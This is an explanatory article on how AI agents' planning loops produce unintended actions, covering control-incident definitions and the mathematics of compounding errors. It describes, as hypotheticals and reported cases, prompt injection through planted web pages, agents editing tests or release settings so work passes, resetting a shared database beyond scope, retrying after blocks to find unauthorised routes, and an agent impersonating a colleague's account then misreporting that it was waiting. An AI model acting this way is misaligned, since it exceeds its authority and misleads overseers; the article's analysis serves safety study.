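# Agent Planning Loops and Unintended Multi-Step Actions in Autonomous AI Systems

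## How an agent chooses its next step, and what makes an action unintended

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's text can cause actions such as running a command, changing a file or sending an email. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text. A chatbot shows that text to a person, but an agent's software checks it for a request to use a tool, carries out the request, appends the result to the text and passes it all back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a message that ends the task or the software reaches a limit on time or money.

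People use agents to repair code, search the web, answer customers and test other AI systems, and in all of these jobs one request leads to many actions. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic news report, cites a count by the identity security company BeyondTrust. Over four weeks, coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten commands per request. The person making the request rarely specifies these commands, so the agent chooses them. Usually the person would have approved its choices, but sometimes the agent does something nobody asked for.

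The task scope is the set of actions that the operator (the person or organisation running the agent) has authorised for a given task, explicitly or by clear implication. An unintended action is any action outside that scope, whatever its cause. Attackers cause only some of these actions. Telling the causes apart requires a fairly exact understanding of how an agent gets from one step to the next.

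### The decision loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It runs the loop, calls the tools and enforces permissions. One pass through the loop is a step, usually a single tool call and its result, and all the steps of a run together make up its trajectory. At step $t$ the history is

$$h_t = (s, u, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $s$ is the operator's standing instruction, $u$ is the user's request, $a_i$ is the action at step $i$ and $o_i$ is the observation that came back from it, such as the output of a command or the text of a web page. At the first step the history holds only $s$ and $u$. Each step then runs as follows.

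1. The model reads $h_t$ along with its current plan $p_{t-1}$, and either keeps the plan or writes a revised one, $p_t$.
2. The model chooses an action $a_t$, typically the name of a tool and the arguments for it.
3. The harness checks the action against its permissions, runs it and records the observation $o_t$.
4. The model judges, from $o_t$ and everything before it, whether the task is done. If it is not, the harness appends the new pair, so that $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_t)$, and the loop starts again.

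Many harnesses combine the numbered steps by getting the judgement, the plan and the action from a single call to the model, which writes a few lines of reasoning and then a tool call. If a reply contains no tool call, the harness treats it as stopping.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an invoicing software company writes to an agent, "The invoice total test is failing. Make it pass, we want to release this afternoon." The agent has a shell, a text interface for running any command on a machine, and an access token, which works like a password for the company's other systems. Someone on the team created the token months ago for a different job and made it broad to save trouble. Whoever holds it can change code in every project, alter the release settings and write to several databases, though the task needs almost none of this access.

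At step 1 the agent runs the test and gets an error because the test expected 107.00 and the code returned 106.99. The model writes a plan to fix the rounding and run the test again. At steps 2 and 3 it opens the relevant file and changes a line. At step 4 it runs the test again and gets a different error, because the test also looks up a customer record that is missing from a database several teams share. The plan no longer fits the situation, and the model has to choose $a_5$.

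An agent chooses its next step by drawing from a probability distribution over possible outputs, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, p_t)$, which the model computes from its input text. Because the choice is a random draw, two runs with the same history can take different actions. At step 5, one run might report the missing record to the engineer while another looks for a way to restore it. The model receives the operator's instruction, the engineer's request, the error message and a stranger's comment on a web page as one sequence of text. Developers label the parts and train models to give the instruction and the request more weight than anything in an observation, but this weighting is a learned tendency with exceptions. Since $h_{t+1}$ contains $h_t$, anything that enters the history early, such as a wrong guess or a misleading log line, can still influence the choice many steps later.

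The agent decides when to stop on the same basis as it makes every other choice. If the output looks like success, it is likely to stop, whether or not the invoice code is right. If the history makes the job look bigger than the request, it may continue past the point where the engineer would have wanted it to stop.

### Three ways to arrange the loop

In the most common arrangement, the model reasons briefly before every action. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought, takes an action, receives an observation, and then writes another thought. The plan is whatever the latest thought contains. This suits work in which surprises are normal, like the invoice test, where the model responds to the error at step 4 in its thought at step 5. But any observation can redirect the run, including one that an attacker wrote,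 and nothing requires step 14 to serve the purpose that the model wrote down at step 1.

In a second arrangement, the model writes the whole plan as a list of subtasks before it acts, and then the same model or a cheaper one works through the list. A person can read the plan before anything happens. If the planner has seen only the instruction and the request, no web page can have shaped the plan. But the planner also doesn't know what the agent will find as it works. A planner that has seen only one error message might reasonably start with "Fix the rounding" and leave out the missing record. These designs therefore usually allow replanning when a subtask fails, which lets observations influence the plan again. Each subtask also leaves much undecided, since a hundred different commands could count as "get the test to pass".

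Other designs add self-review, in which a second model call reads the result of the agent's action and writes a criticism that goes into the text for the next attempt. In Reflexion, a well-known version that Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, the model writes a note on what went wrong after a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. Self-review helps most when there is a clear outside signal to check against, such as a test that passes or fails. It does less to keep the agent within the scope of its task. If the review checks only whether the test passes, it pushes the agent toward passing by whatever route. A reviewer that uses the same model and reads the same history may well repeat the misreading it should catch. Review after the action also comes too late if the action was irreversible, meaning that no later step can undo it.

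Real products combine these arrangements. A coding agent may keep a to-do list, reason before each command and run the tests at the end, and it can have the weaknesses of all three.

### Memory, summaries and sub-agents

The notation so far assumes that the model receives the full history at every step, but in a long run it often receives only a context, $c_t = f(h_t)$, where $f$ is whatever the harness does to select and shorten the history. The choice of action then depends on $c_t$, so anything $f$ leaves out has no influence on that step.

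Summarising is the usual form of $f$. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, usually written by a model. Suppose the engineer had mentioned in passing that another team was using the shared database this week. A summary written forty steps later might keep the state of the rounding bug but drop that remark, because it had no bearing on the bug. From then on, nothing in the agent's context would restrict its use of the database, although the engineer would still believe she had imposed a restriction.

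An agent with memory saves notes to a file or a database, and the harness loads them into later runs. A note such as "resetting the database fixes this test" saves time when the problem comes up again. But a bad inference, or a sentence that an attacker planted, can also carry over into a later run, where nobody would think to look for it.

An agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which has its own loop and history. The sub-agent's $u$ is a brief that a model wrote, so it receives the engineer's words second-hand or not at all. The first agent receives the sub-agent's final report as a single observation. The brief may omit a restriction the engineer set, and the report may omit an unwelcome detail.

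### A plan is text, and text enforces nothing

In all the common designs, the plan is text in the context that makes some actions more probable and others less so. If the plan reads "change only the invoice code" but the model produces a command that resets the shared database, the harness checks the command against its permissions, not against the plan. It finds that the token allows the command and runs it without an error. Even where the harness stores the plan as a checklist and feeds it to the model one item at a time, the model still decides which commands count as carrying out the item. Some less common designs turn the plan into a fixed program that the harness executes line by line, and in those the plan does constrain the run.

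The operator's standing instruction has the same weakness. A well-trained model will mostly follow "Do not touch shared systems", but if the agent's access token doesn't cover shared systems, that limit holds regardless of what the model produces.

Let $S$ be the task scope, the actions that the operator has authorised, and let $P$ be the actions that the credentials and the harness permit. An action is unintended when $a_t \notin S$. The harness stops it only if $a_t \notin P$ as well and the block has no loophole. The agent can therefore take any action in $P$ but outside $S$, even though it is not authorised to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, illustrates this gap with two examples: a research agent may be allowed to inspect code but not to contact its maintainer, and a purchasing agent may be allowed to compare offers but not to place an order.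 In the invoice case the gap is enormous, because $S$ covers edits to one project and $P$ covers most of the company.

There are several places where the run could cross from one into the other.

- At step 5 the agent could use the token to restore the shared database from an old copy. The record comes back, the test passes, and another team loses a week of data.
- It could edit the test so that it no longer looks for the record, or mark it as one to skip. Whether this lies outside the scope is a matter for argument. Tests are sometimes wrong, and fixing a wrong test is ordinary work, but an engineer who mentions a release presumably wants to know that the invoices are right.
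- It could leave the test alone and change the release settings, so that a failing test no longer blocks a release.
- It could search the web for the error message and land on a page where somebody has planted the advice to run a certain script, which sends the token to a stranger.
- It could fix everything properly, read "we want to release this afternoon" as part of the job, and publish the release itself.

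Only the web page involves an attacker. Most of the others keep to the letter of "make it pass".

### Steering, drift and plain error

In steering, an outside party causes unintended actions by placing text or data where the loop will read it. The planted advice on the web page is the standard form, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection because the instructions are hidden in material that the agent reads while it works. The attacker never touches the model or the harness and only has to get a sentence into some $o_i$.

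Drift is a departure from the assigned goal or scope with no attacker involved. The goal may change, as when an agent that set out to fix a rounding bug ends up reorganising the code around it. Or the agent may keep the goal but exceed the scope to reach it, which is overreach. The database reset was overreach, though it met the engineer's measure of success, which was a passing test.

A plain error is an authorised step that the agent carries out badly. If the change to the rounding makes the total 107.01, the agent has failed at its task, but it was doing what the engineer asked and the mistake harms nobody outside the project. The distinction is less clear when a mistake affects something outside the agent's authorised scope. For example, a delete command with a mistyped path can wipe a folder that belongs to someone else. Even though the cause is a typing mistake, this counts as an unintended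 action because the term is defined by what the agent had authority to do.

These distinctions concern causes, and the actions themselves often look identical. The command that resets the database could follow from a planted web page, the model's own search for a shortcut, or a mistaken belief that the database was a private copy. Some cases are mixed. Suppose a well-meaning colleague left a comment in the code saying "if this test breaks, just reset the database," when the database was not yet shared. The comment steers the run in the everyday sense, but there is no attacker, and it would be odd to call the reset the agent's own idea.

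In principle a test exists for cause. Remove the suspect observation $o_k$ from the history and see whether the probability of the action falls:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) \quad \text{against} \quad \pi(a_t \mid h_t \setminus o_k).$$

If the reset becomes rare when the web page is removed from the context, the page caused it. Because the agent's choices are sampled, an investigator needs many reruns rather than one, using the same version of the model and a complete record of what was in the context.

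### The agencies' definition of a control incident

The distinction between steering and everything else now has some official standing in the United States, because NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses it throughout. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents. Three federal agencies published it on 16 October 2026: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. "Super intelligence", or SI, here means artificial intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident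 Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications where they would previously have written "artificial intelligence". An SI agent is therefore an AI agent, meaning at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools and lets it act toward a goal.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions". Those actions must also compromise the policies, controls or security measures, "explicit or implicit", that the operator uses to define the intended task scope or ensure human oversight. Because these measures can be implicit, the database reset would qualify if the loss was serious enough, even though nobody had written down that the database was off limits. Because the definition also covers oversight, an agent that switched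 off the recording of its own commands could cause a control incident even if it did nothing else outside its task. An incident need not harm an outside party, and it may happen during development, evaluation or ordinary use. The agencies use the term "near-miss" for cases where no incident occurred but one was imminent or reasonably foreseeable. The threshold for "significant" remains loose, and the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work.

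The agencies compare the new term "control incident", where the AI system is the source, with the older legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's machines without anyone directing it to. A control incident can also have nothing to do with computer security. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised movements of physical machinery.

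"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. According to a footnote, actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model count as instructed, and the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. So an agent that resets the database to get the test through causes a control incident under this definition, but one that resets it following instructions on a planted web page does not, even though the same data is lost. The definition does not mention what the agent was trying to do, so by its wording even the mistyped delete command could qualify if it was significant and broke through some control.

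"Control incident" is a narrower term than "unintended action", which includes steering and has no threshold of significance. Two people counting from the same logs will get different totals if one counts control incidents and the other counts unintended actions.

There is a case for the narrow definition. The lawyer Frances M. Green, writing in the National Law Review, treats "uninstructed" as the critical qualifier and asks whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. The answer determines what to investigate. After an injection, investigators need to find out who planted the text and how it got in. After overreach, they need to examine the model's training, the wording of the task and the breadth of the token's permissions. Eurasia Review makes much the same point about causes and investigations. Injection fits less neatly into the two categories proposed in NIST slides on the problem,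 which are attacks on AI and incidents that AI induces through misuse or malfunction. An agent that follows a planted instruction seems to belong in both, because it is attacked and then does damage itself.

The main practical objection to excluding injected actions is that, during an incident, investigators often don't know why the agent acted. Lebanon24 reports this objection from an article by a BeyondTrust expert, which the company sponsored on the technology site BleepingComputer. In the expert's view, investigators should first ask whose credentials the agent used, because they do have an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions, and ask why it used them later. BeyondTrust sells products that show whose credentials were used, so it has an interest in putting that question first. However, participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 described similar difficulties. According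 to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they found that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss both prompt injections and unauthorised agent actions. They also found incidents hard to reproduce, because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions.

The agencies ask who directed the action and don't consider the agent's aims, so "intent" is not quite the right word for what is missing. The objection still holds, though. To call an action uninstructed, an investigator has to show that no adversary's text influenced it through anything the agent read, including notes saved from earlier runs and reports from sub-agents. That requires repeated reruns of the kind described above, using a full history. A company whose database is being wiped will revoke the token before it tries to classify the action.

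How much this counts against the definition depends on who is applying it. In training and evaluation, where the agencies' main audience works, the operator usually built the environment and can keep the whole history, so it has a fair chance of establishing the cause within days. A company that only uses an agent has a poorer chance. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga points out that when a vendor hosts the agent, the trajectory stays with the vendor, and the customer has only the logs of its own systems. The agencies say their practices may also apply to such companies, which will often need the vendor's records to tell whether an action was unintended.

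The same executive also complains that leaving out injected actions creates a blind spot for victims, who suffer the same intrusion whoever gave the order. This seems half right. An injected agent that breaks into a system still causes a cybersecurity incident under the older definition, and he advises victims to report it as one. But anyone who counts only control incidents will miss the agent's part in it.

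He also mentions a type of case that fits none of the categories well. In some incidents that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the models' instructions described the environment as an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. No adversary was involved. The operator had directed the models to attack and had described the targets wrongly. The agencies' wording does not settle whether an attack on a real company is "uninstructed" in those circumstances.

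## Theory: how small error rates add up over many steps

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most long tasks, because a long task gives it many chances to go wrong. The simplest model of this needs only one number. Let $p$ now stand for the step accuracy, the probability that the agent carries out a single step correctly. Suppose that $p$ is the same at every step, that the outcome of one step has no bearing on the next, and that a single error ruins the task. The agent then has to get all $t$ steps right, which happens with probability

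$$\Pr(\text{success over } t \text{ steps}) = p \times p \times \dots \times p = p^t.$$

To find how long a task the agent can finish with some chosen probability $s$, set $p^t = s$ and take logarithms:

$$t \ln p = \ln s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For an even chance of success, $s = 0.5$. A task can then have $0.6931/0.01005$, or about 69, steps at a step accuracy of 0.99, and about 693 at 0.999. If the required chance of success is higher, the task must be considerably shorter.

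| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When $p$ is close to 1, $\ln p$ is close to $-(1-p)$, so the 50% length is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles this length.

### Two readings of the same formula

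The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, used this formula to argue that language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time are "doomed". His slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), assume that each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling such models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

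Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same two assumptions and reach a hopeful conclusion. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. Each doubling of task length also takes a smaller gain than the last, such as from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%. Scores on a short-task benchmark could therefore level off while the length of feasible tasks kept doubling.

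The two sides agree about the mathematics, but LeCun treats $\epsilon$ as a flaw built into the architecture, while Sinha and colleagues treat it as an error rate that better models reduce. The formula doesn't show which view is right. It implies that any error rate above zero is too high for a task of unlimited length, but people give agents tasks of a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Some values of $\epsilon$ are also hard to believe. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) calculates that at 1% per token, half of all answers would be wrong by about 70 tokens. Models regularly write correct programs much longer than that, so either $\epsilon$ is far below 1% or most tokens counted as errors do no lasting harm.

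The argument's assumptions are easier to dispute than its algebra. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independent errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* disputes the other assumption, that errors are permanent. A model that reasons in writing can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Agents have even more opportunity to do this, since a failing test or an error message gives them information from outside the model. Because errors can be corrected, the argument does not prove that long runs must fail, but how often models correct themselves remains an open question.

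### The chance of an unintended action

The same arithmetic applies to actions outside the task scope. If each step has a probability $q$ of being an unintended action, the chance of at least one in $t$ steps is

$$1 - (1-q)^t.$$

With $q = 0.001$, the chance of at least one unintended action is about 5% over 50 steps and 63% over 1,000. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 steps, $q$ would have to be about one in 100,000. The steps can be spread across many runs. If each of the 1.28 million commands in BeyondTrust's count had a one-in-a-million chance of being unintended, the chance of at least one unintended command would be about 72%.

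A step can be accurate and still be out of scope. The database reset in the invoice case was accurate in the sense that it did what the agent meant it to do and got the test to pass. Raising $p$ therefore does not necessarily lower $q$, and it may encourage operators to assign longer tasks. Suppose $q$ stays at 0.001 while $p$ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, and operators always assign tasks just long enough that the agent finishes half of them. Runs grow from 69 steps to 693, and the chance of an unintended action in each run grows from 7% to 50%.

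A constant $q$ is unlikely, though, because most steps give the agent little opportunity to leave the scope. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent.

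When the risk varies between steps, $q_t$ can denote the chance of a first unintended action at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The chance of at least one unintended action by step $t$ is then $1 - (1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_t)$. Ten steps with a 10% risk each, among 990 harmless ones, give a total risk of 65%, nearly the same as 1,000 steps at 0.1% each. But in the first case, an operator who could recognise the ten risky steps would only need to check those.

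Steps that follow a block are likely to be among the risky ones. When the harness refuses a command or a tool fails, an agent that keeps trying takes more steps than the task needed. In an example from Wang and colleagues, repeated failures turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, which at $q = 0.001$ raises the risk from 2% to 8%. Retrying probably adds more risk by raising $q$ itself. An agent usually tries the obvious, authorised route first, so the routes left after several refusals include more that the operator never meant to allow. By trying them one after another, the agent is in effect searching for actions that its permissions allow but its scope does not.

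A simple model shows how much persistence matters. Suppose that each new attempt after a block has a probability $w$ of being an unintended action that goes through. If it isn't, the agent gives up with probability $g$ and otherwise tries again. The eventual chance of an unintended action is

$$w + (1-w)(1-g)\,w + \dots = \frac{w}{1-(1-w)(1-g)}.$$

With $w = 0.05$, an agent that gives up half the time has a 10% chance of ending in an unintended action, while one that gives up only 5% of the time has a 51% chance. The formula assumes that a way around the block exists. If the agent's credentials give no access outside the scope and the block has no loophole, $w$ is zero and persistence only wastes time.

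### When one mistake leads to more

The expression $p^t$ gives only the probability that a run is free of errors. A run that goes wrong at step 3 counts the same as one that goes wrong at step 97, although the first agent may act on a false belief for nearly a hundred steps. An older result from imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying an expert's recorded decisions, is about the damage that follows an error.

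Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from a small error rate can grow with the square of the task's length. For example, a program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver has mostly seen the road from the middle of the lane. A small steering error takes it to the edge, where it has few examples to copy, so it's more likely to err again. Because its own actions have changed the situations it faces, its measured accuracy on the recordings no longer applies.

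*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it's still in familiar situations, and after its first error it's lost and gets every remaining step wrong. In a task of $N$ steps, the first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $N-t+1$ steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore

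$$N\epsilon + (N-1)\epsilon(1-\epsilon) + \dots + \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{N-1} \;\le\; \epsilon\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2}.$$

The right-hand side grows with $N^2$, although the number of wrong steps cannot exceed $N$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the expected number of wrong steps is about 4.9 for a 100-step task and 18.8 for a 200-step task. If errors did not affect later steps, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

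This is a worst case, and the training method affects how closely a learner approaches it. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) notes that the quadratic bound is tight for plain copying. It also describes a remedy called DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations the learner gets into, so the bound grows in proportion to the task's length rather than its square. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* found that in the worst case, even letting the learner query the expert brings no improvement.

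Language models first learn by imitation, predicting text that people wrote, and few of those texts show what to do after partly deleting a shared database. But developers now also train models by rewarding results, which can teach a model to correct mistakes in its own earlier output, as Sinha and colleagues point out. The quadratic bound is therefore most informative about models trained only by imitation. Models can also get worse after their own mistakes even in familiar situations. Sinha and colleagues measured a drop in step accuracy that they attributed partly to earlier mistakes remaining in the context.

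Self-conditioning, in which an agent's earlier errors make later ones more likely, can't lower the probability of an error-free run because it begins only after the first error. It does lead to more errors after that and makes it harder for the agent to get back on track. Multiplying together step accuracies averaged over all runs may therefore understate the chance of an error-free run, since the averages include steps that agents took after making an error.

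### A constant hazard, measured in human time

There is no natural unit for a step, since one shell command may list the files in a folder and another may move a whole database. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a skilled person would take to do it. He used results from the research organisation METR, where Thomas Kwa and colleagues had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly technical. They estimated each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a stated probability.

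Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate $\lambda$. For every minute of work by the human clock, the chance of a fatal error is the same, given that none has happened yet. The probability of completing a task of length $t$ is then $e^{-\lambda t}$, the same curve as radioactive decay, and the agent's 50% time horizon $T_{50}$ is its half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. For any other probability $s$,

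$$\frac{T_s}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln s}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 52 seconds. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons that were a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons, somewhat below Ord's figure of 0.32.

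Ord has since dropped the hypothesis. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that added a second parameter, $k$, to let the hazard change during a task:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/c)^k},$$

where $c$ sets the timescale. The hazard is constant when $k = 1$, falls when $k$ is below 1 and rises when it's above 1. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. At $k = 0.6$, the agent with the one-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 3 seconds. Ord warns that the 99% figure is deeply uncertain, since another curve that fits the data about as well gives an answer some twenty times as long.

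An agent's hazard may appear to fall over a long run merely because tasks differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The overall success rate is 45% at one hour and 36% at two. A constant hazard that gave 45% at one hour would give only 20% at two, so the agent appears to get more reliable as it works. But its hazard is constant within each task, and the overall rate holds up because almost all the successes at two hours come from the easy tasks.

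In the preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that this is a general problem. A time-horizon curve of the usual shape that seems to show a falling hazard could equally come from tasks with constant or even rising hazards. Running each task more than once can help tell these cases apart. With a constant hazard, two runs of the same task both succeed with probability $(e^{-\lambda t})^2 = e^{-\lambda(2t)}$, which is also the probability that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This equality still holds for a mix of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mix is the same at every length. If both runs succeed more often than one run does on a task twice as long, the evidence points to a rising hazard.

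When Zhao applied this test to METR's public data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a hazard that rises on average. That finding depends on several assumptions that the data can't verify, and in the newer release the evidence for it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually been timed on. Even a firm finding of rising hazard could mean either that errors compound within a run or that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. An operator can't yet tell from these data whether the tenth hour of a run is more dangerous than the first.

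### Letting the agent recover

All the models so far treat an error as fatal, but a programmer who breaks the code and repairs it two commands later has lost very little. To allow for repair, put the agent in one of two states, on track or off track. At each step an on-track agent goes wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and an off-track agent gets back with probability $r$. If $x_t$ is the probability of being on track at step $t$, then

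$$x_{t+1} = (1-\epsilon)\,x_t + r\,(1-x_t).$$

This settles where $x_{t+1} = x_t$, which gives

$$x = \frac{r}{r+\epsilon}.$$

With an error rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0.2, the agent's long-run probability of being on track is $0.2/0.21$, or about 95%. The probability gets very close to that level within about 20 steps and stays there. Under the model without recovery, the same agent would have about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error and almost no chance of completing 1,000. A modest ability to repair mistakes prevents the collapse that LeCun's argument predicts.

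However, the result is sensitive to the recovery rate $r$. If $r$ drops to 0.02 and the error rate stays the same, the agent is on track only two-thirds of the time. To recover, the agent must notice that something is wrong, and there is some reason to doubt that agents do so reliably. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence against the mistaken belief was in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. We can't estimate $r$ from these figures, because the sample included only failed runs, and runs in which an agent noticed its mistake and recovered would mostly have succeeded.

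Although this agent is on track 95% of the time, it spends nearly 50 of every 1,000 steps off track, in spells that last five steps on average. Those steps may not matter if the task ends with a correct file, but during each spell the agent still has its credentials and is acting on a false picture of the situation.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Now add a third state that the agent can't leave, which it enters by taking an irreversible action such as deleting data that has no backup. Suppose that an off-track agent enters it with probability $b$ at each step. Each off-track spell then ends in one of two ways, and the share that ends irreversibly is $b/(b+r)$. When the probabilities are small compared with $r$, the chance per step over a long run is approximately

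$$\frac{\epsilon\, b}{\epsilon + r + b}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $r = 0.2$ as before, and $b = 0.01$, the chance of an irreversible action is about 0.00046 per step, which adds up to 4% within 100 steps, 36% within 1,000 and 90% within 5,000. Recovery stopped the length of the run from mattering in the two-state model, but here the total risk keeps growing with the number of steps as long as $b$ is above zero. Recovery still reduces that risk, and doubling its rate to 0.4 lowers the figure for 1,000 steps from 36% to 21%. Wang and colleagues use the same three-state model with harsher illustrative numbers ($\epsilon = 0.03$, $b = 0.05$), and find that raising $r$ from 0 to 0.25 lifts the chance of avoiding irreversible failure over 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

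Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the agent spends at least one step off track before doing lasting harm. Sometimes the first mistake is itself irreversible, as when an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong address. If one error in ten is irreversible, the chance of such an error is 0.001 per on-track step, and the total chance of lasting harm over 1,000 steps is about 62%, close to the figure from the model with no recovery. When an error is irreversible, only preventing the action would help.

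An attempt at recovery can also cause harm. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost. Retrying is sensible when a step has failed, but this payment went through, so the agent pays twice if it tries again. Wang and colleagues cite the benchmark UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. Restoring the agent to an earlier state doesn't help either. If the agent that renamed its account had restored an earlier copy of its memory, the account would still have been called Alex Turner, but the agent would not have remembered renaming it.

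### Data that would test the assumptions

The assumption that success falls off as $p^t$ is the easiest to check because it requires only the success rate at several task lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested it with 10,664 runs. A curve of this form fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed near perfect up to some critical length and then failed abruptly. An operator who had tested such a model only on shorter tasks could not have predicted the failure from the curve.

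*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that success fell faster than the formula predicts for most of its ten models, and attributes this to errors that make further errors more likely. Qwen3 30B, for example, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts $0.758^4$, or 33%. However, average success across all ten models fell more slowly than the formula predicts, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on the long ones, compared with a prediction of about 34%. Longer tasks may differ from short ones in difficulty as well as length, which is the problem Zhao identified. A cleaner test would use the same task cut off at several points, with repeated runs at each.

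Testing whether errors are independent and whether agents recover from them requires records of individual steps. An experimenter can plant an error in the context and compare what follows with a run that has a clean history, which separates the effect of the error from the difficulty of the task. For existing logs, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, sort steps into a small number of states, estimate the probability of moving between them, and test whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves predictions of the next. If it does, a model like the ones above, in which only the current state matters, is too simple. Their method passed its checks on seven controlled sets of runs, but they leave raw records from the widely used benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench to future work.

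The figures for unintended actions are the hardest to obtain. To estimate $q$, someone has to judge whether each step was inside the task scope and count the steps that offered an opportunity to leave it, since averaging over harmless steps will make almost any agent look safe. Estimating $w$ and $g$ would require records of what the agent did after each refusal, including failed attempts. Estimating $b$ would require labeling each action by whether anyone could have reversed it, which depends on the backups and settings of the systems involved as much as on the agent.

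## Experiments without an attacker: growing error rates and shifting goals

Sinha and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's history to test whether one mistake makes the next more likely. They used a task simple enough to rule out bad planning or missing knowledge as the cause of failure.

### A running sum

The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to a set of common five-letter words. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the correct total is 12 after "apple" and then −18 after "chair". The words serve as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

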